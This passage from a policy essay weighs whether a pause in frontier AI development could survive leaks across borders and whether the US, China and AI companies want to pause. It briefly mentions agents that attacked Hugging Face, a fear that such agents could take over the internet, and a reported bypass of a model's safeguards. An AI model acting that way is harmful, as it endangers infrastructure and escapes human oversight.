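Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make the strongest official claim about distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, it is more plausible that copying accounts for as much of the follower's progress as it does in Gan's model, 81%.

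But the agencies don't estimate a share, and some of their details can't be right. They say that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but neither of those had come out by then. SCSP points out that benchmark scores can't separate copying from China's own engineering. By its reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. On the agencies' account, several of these campaigns were under way while the gap grew, so copying, though it evidently helps, doesn't guarantee that a follower keeps up.

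### Stolen models and researchers who leave

Theft is the channel with the least public evidence. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company, and warn that others may have gone unnoticed. They consider AI models easier targets than nuclear secrets because companies keep the models in networked data centres. A pause would make theft more rewarding, because a stolen model would stay level with the frontier until the leader restarted, rather than going out of date within months.

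Researchers also carry knowledge across borders, and so far this has mostly helped the United States. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, in 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Among researchers who published at leading AI conferences, 38% earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72% now work at American institutions.

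A long pause could reverse that flow. Some researchers would leave if they could no longer work on more capable models, and China already recruits abroad through state programmes such as Qiming. Those who left would take their knowledge of controlled methods with them, although governments can use export rules to punish anyone who passes it on.

### Chips that cross the border

Chips let the follower do more of its own research, while the other channels carry knowledge. Smuggled chips may already make up about a third of China's compute, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Anthropic reports that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

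Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was possible because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

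Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in the region, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Its deals with Nvidia are reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Sales therefore continued for at least five months after the investigation began, about as long as China's entire lag.

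Some chips cross the border legally. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the US government's presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips and introduced case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount it sells for use in the United States.

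### What still leaks during a pause

If the leader stopped, some of these channels would dry up and others wouldn't:

| Channel | During a pause by the leader |
|---|---|
| Papers and new products | No new advances in capability to learn from |
| Open-weight models | Existing models stay available |
| Distillation | Continues, but can't take the follower past the models it is copying |
| Theft | One success could bring the follower level |
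| Researchers who leave | May increase, because there is less work for them |
| Chips | Continue to arrive unless the government blocks them |

A pause slows the follower by leaving it less new work to copy, which is why a six-month lead lasted 12 months in the earlier 30-point example. But if the follower quadrupled its compute with smuggled and rented chips, its own research would run twice as fast, given Gan's diminishing returns, and it would catch up in about eight months.

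A leader that planned to pause would therefore want to stop leaks well beforehand. In the same example, if it halved the rate of copying on the day it stopped, it could pause for about 16 and a half months instead of 12. If it halved the rate years earlier and kept advancing, the gap would settle at 60 points instead of 30, and it could then pause for about 24 months. The gap would take about ten months to grow from 30 points to 45.

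### Could the work move elsewhere?

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining in 2021 shows how quickly computing can leave a country that prohibits it. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China had nearly half of the world's Bitcoin mining that spring. Miners shipped their machines abroad or switched them off, but the ban didn't reduce mining worldwide for long. By August the United States had the largest share, about 35%. By the autumn, roughly a fifth of the world's mining was back in China, most of it hidden.

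Frontier AI would be harder to move. A miner can run a few independent machines wherever electricity is cheap. Training a frontier model usually takes tens of thousands of chips in constant communication, with enough power for a town. A company could copy its model to another continent within a day and fly its researchers there within a week, but it would still need a data center to run experiments in. Few of the world's advanced AI chips are outside the United States and China, and other customers are already using most of those.

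Limited compute would slow a company that moved, but wouldn't stop it. Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained models abroad when rules at home left them short of chips. A company that could rent a tenth of its usual compute abroad would do research at about a third of its former speed, by Gan's assumption about returns. Relocation is therefore a small problem for a pause of a few months. But over several years a company could build new data centres abroad, so a long pause would have to control where new chips go.

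Some companies wouldn't need to move to avoid a national pause, because they already work in several countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a rule that covered only research in the United States would leave its British staff free to continue. OpenAI's investors include Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX, which could put money into a developer in another country if OpenAI had to stop.

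### The hard border of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government tried to stop AI from crossing borders by ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

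An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government acted after another company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards. The government had already asked Anthropic, without success, to hold back the models. It wanted them locked down until its own security agencies had strengthened their defences. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen amounted to asking a model to read some code and fix the flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

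The order was almost the reverse of a pause, because it stopped people from using two finished models and let American staff continue to develop new ones. It is still relevant to hard borders, because the government could shut off a model within hours, but only by cutting off its own citizens too. The order probably did little to stop copying. According to the security agencies, Moonshot still got enough data from Fable 5 to use in Kimi K3, which it announced in July. Since nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 while the order was in force, Moonshot must have collected the data before or after that period.

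Allies took the order as a warning. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch", according to the German broadcaster DW, and French president Emmanuel Macron said France wouldn't buy models that someone else could turn off overnight. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quoted an analyst who said export controls always encourage alternative suppliers, and suggested that Chinese models might benefit. Repeated surprises like this would make it harder for a country to persuade others to join a pause, or to stay out of the race during one.

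If the government had kept foreign staff away from frontier models for long, it could also have driven those staff to competitors abroad. Just Security recommends vetting employees according to what they can access. Most would need only a basic check, while those who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. Defence and semiconductor companies have worked this way for decades, because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

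### Rules that follow the company or the chip

A government can also write rules that apply outside its borders. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department confirmed that its chip restrictions depend on where a company is headquartered, so a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A pause could work the same way. A law that barred American companies and their subsidiaries from training more capable models anywhere would cover Google's researchers in London, though it couldn't stop them from resigning to join a foreign company.

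In November the Commerce Department extended its rules to rented computing. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, ABC News reports. Exporters also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Johnson says data centres and chip sellers must also check who ultimately owns or controls their customers.

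Rules of this kind reach far, but governments don't always enforce them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), another law firm, reports that after the May guidance, otherwise compliant data centres could keep using the chips they already had until further notice. When critics asked why restrictions on Megaspeed had come so late, President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government in the middle of a pause would also be tempted to delay restrictions to avoid a confrontation, particularly if it was trying to negotiate.

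*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that chip controls do more harm than good. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, Japan and the Netherlands joined the controls reluctantly, and the controls made it harder to cooperate with China on safety. Anthropic disagrees about the benefits and points to Chinese executives who name the shortage of chips as their main constraint. Both can be right, because controls may slow China and still make an agreement harder to reach.

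### When shared suppliers help

A joint pause is easier to enforce because companies depend on the same suppliers. Goldstein (2026) thinks enforcement would be infeasible without control of the chip supply chain (*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). If both governments agreed to a pause, they could ask the few companies that make advanced chips to report or withhold new chips, so neither government would have to rely entirely on the other's declarations.

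New chips matter more than those already in circulation because total computing capacity is growing so fast. Goldstein reports that the capacity of AI chips has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. At that rate, it more than quadruples each year, so more than three quarters of the capacity that will exist a year from now hasn't been built. Two governments that controlled the new supply could therefore tolerate some past smuggling. The movement of people between countries would also matter less if AI took over most AI research, because Anthropic expects that the pace of progress would then depend entirely on compute.

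This works only while China still needs foreign chips and chipmaking equipment. Critics of export controls think the controls push China to build its own supply chain, which no outside company could report on or shut down. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's efforts threaten the American lead in chips, and expects Huawei's output to fall further behind Nvidia's. If Anthropic is right, the shared supply chain should remain useful for some years.

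### Which pauses can survive open borders?

A pause of several years would fail if it bound only the companies on one country's territory. Researchers could leave that country, investors could pay for data centres abroad, and the rival would keep buying or renting chips. Rules that still applied to companies and chips abroad would help, but the rival would eventually overtake the leader through its own research.

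If a pause lasts no longer than the lead, companies that work across borders weaken it mostly beforehand, through leaks that shorten the lead. Once the pause begins, a follower that relied on copying slows down, and companies have too little time to move much work abroad. The main dangers during the pause are the theft of a frontier model and a rapid increase in the follower's supply of chips. A leader that slows development instead of pausing it also benefits from the follower's reliance on copying, because the follower then has less to copy.

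A coordinated pause gains the most from links between the two countries, provided the agreement also covers chips in other countries. Inspectors who counted every chip in China would still miss a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia. Open borders also let safety research spread to whoever needs it, which matters a great deal if the follower's AI could still cause a catastrophe after the leader has made its own AI safe.

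Preparing to pause alone can make a joint pause harder to enforce later. A leader that expects to pause alone has good reason to cut its rival off from chips as early as possible. But if the rival responds by learning to make its own, a later agreement can no longer be enforced through chip suppliers, which would have been the easiest way.

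## Do the governments and companies that would have to pause want to?

The models rest on assumptions about what each side wants, but in 2026 the real companies and governments described their own positions. Most of the leading American AI companies now say they want to slow down, but far fewer people in charge want to stop. Anthropic, which has made the most detailed proposals, would have the American industry pause only if China did too, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has committed even to slowing down.

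### From an option to a speed limit

The summer's proposals were for the ability to slow AI development if needed. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees asked in a statement of 28 July for tools to use if slowing down ever became necessary, and that senior executives signed too. The blogger Simon Willison names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. Someone could support both proposals while thinking that AI was moving at about the right speed.

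In September, Amodei asked companies to slow down in fact. He feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
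3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which doesn't slow development but would let outsiders check whether a company had slowed. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* that the evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI made the same commitment.

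The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, both backed Amodei's essay. OpenAI said Google DeepMind was already in talks with it and Anthropic. But other technology executives disliked the suggestion that companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Three days after the essay came out, Nvidia's chief executive argued against slowing down and advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

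*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

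In the same essay, Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Six days later, he wrote that the United States should not pause alone but should try for a global pause that included China. He thought China's chances of joining were "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). A pause that included China would remove the first of his three reasons but not the other two, so his December position is a real change, though he expects it to make little difference.

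### What the companies have slowed

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company stopping, and it did so before any of these essays appeared. Axios reported in July that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. That shows a company can stop when it is frightened enough, but OpenAI was responding to its own accident and wasn't offering to hold back in general.

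Anthropic has slowed some of its work without such an accident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company delayed pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the meantime, it moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

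Six weeks is a substantial delay for a company whose American competitors may be only a month or two behind. It is also between a sixth and a third of the American raw lead over China, if that lead is four to eight months. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November, but embedded evaluators could check.

Anthropic's other new measure is much weaker. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future models more capable. This is a trial version of the proposed speed limit, with a wait at most a quarter as long as the proposed minimum. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that humanity loses control after six more generations of models. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the total delay would be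 84 days.

But progress wouldn't stop, because researchers could go on using older models. If a new model would have doubled the speed of research, then 14 days without it costs only seven days of progress. Over six generations, the delays would be:

| Length of each wait | Total delay if all progress stops | Total delay if research continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days |
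| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days |

The last column may still overstate the current delay. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as without it, and a waiting period takes away only the newest model. So the 14-day rule probably delays Anthropic by less than a week per generation. Even the 60-to-90-day version falls short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, unless AI speeds up research much more than it does today.

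Häggström complains that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do. Gan's model gives one reason to hesitate. In the model, total risk rose when only the leader followed a rule requiring companies to do research with older models, and a waiting period is a mild form of that rule. The result is a reason to want the same wait for everyone, but it is a poor excuse for choosing 14 days, since a company with a two-month lead could wait longer at least once without losing its lead.

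Anthropic also dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In the November essay, Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. But he names no test for determining this, so the decision would rest with the people who have most to lose by stopping. The six-week delay was likewise at Anthropic's discretion.

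### Are the calls self-serving?

Many people doubt that the companies mean what they say. Some think the companies warn of danger to advertise their products as powerful, or to distract from the harm AI already does. The most popular theory is regulatory capture, the idea that the big companies want rules only they can satisfy. When Anthropic warned in June about AI that improves itself, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

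In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Several people have given up large sums to leave AI companies and warn about them. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to prevent an arms race. Hedley says OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

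This is convincing evidence that Amodei believes what he says about the danger. It doesn't show that his proposals are disinterested, because a worried executive can still prefer rules that suit his company. The better test is what the rules would do, and two of his proposals are the opposite of what a company looking for protection would normally ask for. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that obey the rules to remain liable for the harm they cause.

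The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss on China. Amodei supports three bills to tighten export controls, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that those controls would hold back. He may be right about the controls, but they would help Anthropic either way. Self-interest can also favour speed. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, and its chief executive wants the race to go faster.

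Critics also say the companies give up nothing by making these offers. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That may be true if everyone slows down equally, and it makes the proposal easier to accept, but it also means that a company's endorsement reveals little about what it would give up. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading earlier in November, rose about 8% on the morning it announced its delays. One morning of trading proves very little, but investors evidently didn't think the delays would ruin the company.

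### What Washington has agreed to

President Trump received Xi Jinping on a state visit in September. Shultz (2026) noted beforehand, in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, that Altman was due to attend the state dinner. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House took steps around the visit to set up a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents, and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either of them to develop AI more slowly.

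On 29 September Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The accord is voluntary. Under it, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Amodei says the accord also recommends steps like his embedded evaluators.

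These commitments provide for supervision but don't limit the speed of development. Nvidia is one of the six companies, so a company can evidently sign without wanting anyone to slow down. All six are American, and the accord gives a Chinese developer no reason to change its plans. The accord could still be useful later, because auditors already working inside the companies would be well placed to verify a slowdown if the government ever ordered one.

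The administration has been less helpful about letting companies slow down together. It is hostile to an antitrust exemption, which leaves them unsure whether they could legally carry out the second of Amodei's steps. So far, the American government seems to want to supervise its companies more closely without slowing them down.

### How officials and experts in China responded

China set out its general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. The initiative calls on developers to keep AI under human control and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, but it doesn't propose a pause. A Chinese official could cite the passage on human control in favour of a joint slowdown, and the passage on exclusive groups against the version that Amodei has offered.

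Amodei's September essay asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei admits pacing will need China's cooperation while he tries to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, also interviewed by the paper, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

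Xiang's description of the plan is largely accurate. Amodei wants talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". In his December post, he said a global pause was less realistic than a slowdown in which democracies constrain China with export and security measures, and China limits its own AI because AI threatens the Communist Party. Anthropic has said democracies must lead in AI. Some American critics agree with the Chinese critics. Shultz, for example, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war.

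Amodei could answer that he fears both a catastrophe and a Chinese victory, and that China will see a plan for reducing both risks as containment. That position is consistent, but it gives China little reason to accept his plan. China would have to slow down, stay behind and still be unable to buy the chips, whereas it would get something close to a tie under Plan A, the agreement that the AI Futures Project recommends.

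The reaction in Beijing is only weak evidence that China would refuse a pause on better terms. The ministry was responding to a package that included export controls, which a trade ministry would have objected to anyway. The essay was also one executive's opinion, although Liu Shaoshan, the third researcher, explained why people in China might see it as more than that. He said that once someone describes AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

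### Why two conditional offers may not produce a pause

Suppose the American and Chinese governments each sincerely promised to stop developing AI if the other did. Because both are developing it today, each could continue for years without breaking its promise. To pause, they would have to stop on the same agreed date, or one would have to stop first. Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale, since Anthropic will adopt the longer waiting period only if OpenAI and its other competitors do too.

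The American and Chinese governments might also mean different things by the same words. The United States could offer a pause assuming that export controls would stay in place, while China could offer one assuming that they would end. Each government would then think the other was refusing a fair deal.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a promise to pause if others do can be harder for a company to carry out than a unilateral pause, though people tend to assume companies would agree to it more readily. To keep the promise, a company has to judge whether the others have really paused, which is unclear if, for example, a competitor cancels its large training runs but continues with small experiments. Irving thinks companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. A company that pauses unilaterally can define the pause to fit its own teams and projects.

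A conditional offer also says little about whether the side making it is sincere. Imagine a government that thinks there is a 30% chance its rival would really stop. A rival that would stop makes a conditional offer 90% of the time, and a rival that wouldn't makes one 80% of the time, because it is good publicity. After hearing the offer, the government should put the chance at

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

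Suppose the rival instead makes a sacrifice, which it would do 60% of the time if it were willing to stop and 10% of the time if it weren't. The same calculation gives a 72% chance that it is willing to stop. In the earlier stag hunt, a country needed to be about 52% confident in its rival before pausing made sense. With these invented numbers, the sacrifice would be enough to justify pausing, but the offer would not.

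People who plan to pause later have the same trouble convincing others. In the autumn, Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), in which worried people stop building AI at once and tell the world why. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander still supports a global pause and objects mainly to campaigns that ask only for SURA. He wants to keep open Plan C, in which a careful company gets ahead and then uses its lead to work on safety. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that Plan C is in practice the same as racing to dominate, because both involve building dangerous AI as fast as possible on the grounds that "we are the good guys".

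Buterin's comparison is unfair to the last stage of Plan C, when the careful company would stop and the other would not. Until then, however, both companies behave the same way, so a rival has no reason to trust the one with better intentions. By the time the careful company stops, it may be too late to coordinate with the rival.

### Steps that would be hard to fake

Irving's own proposal avoids some of these problems. One company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, moves the staff to safety research and products, and invites others to join. If nobody does, it resumes training. The company gives up more than it would by making a promise, but much less than it would by dropping out of the race. The proposal would work best if the company said in advance when it would decide whether to resume and what it would count as joining. Otherwise, it would face the same ambiguous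 evidence at the end.

Anthropic could take an even smaller step by waiting 60 days instead of 14 before using its next frontier model for capability research. If the model would have doubled the speed of research, this would set its research back about a month. METR or another evaluator could publish the dates and confirm that nobody had used the model for capability research during the wait. OpenAI could then match the wait or explain why it wouldn't, and Anthropic could go back to 14 days for the following model if OpenAI didn't respond.

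The American government could easily start by giving companies narrow legal permission to delay models together. It would reveal more about its motives by saying which chip restrictions it would relax and what inspections it would want in return, since a government that only wanted to keep China behind would be reluctant to offer to relax any. China could name its own terms for a slowdown, which would show whether it objects to slowing down or only to the export controls. It could also let foreign evaluators into one of its leading developers for a trial period, as American companies are beginning to do with evaluators of their own.

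The new hotline offers an easier test. Reporting an accident would somewhat embarrass a government but wouldn't slow its progress in AI, so a country that intended to race might well do it, and a report would be only mild evidence of goodwill. A failure to report would be stronger evidence about a government's intentions. If either government had another incident like the attack on Hugging Face and the other learned of it from the newspapers, it would be hard to believe that the government that kept quiet was ready to accept inspectors.
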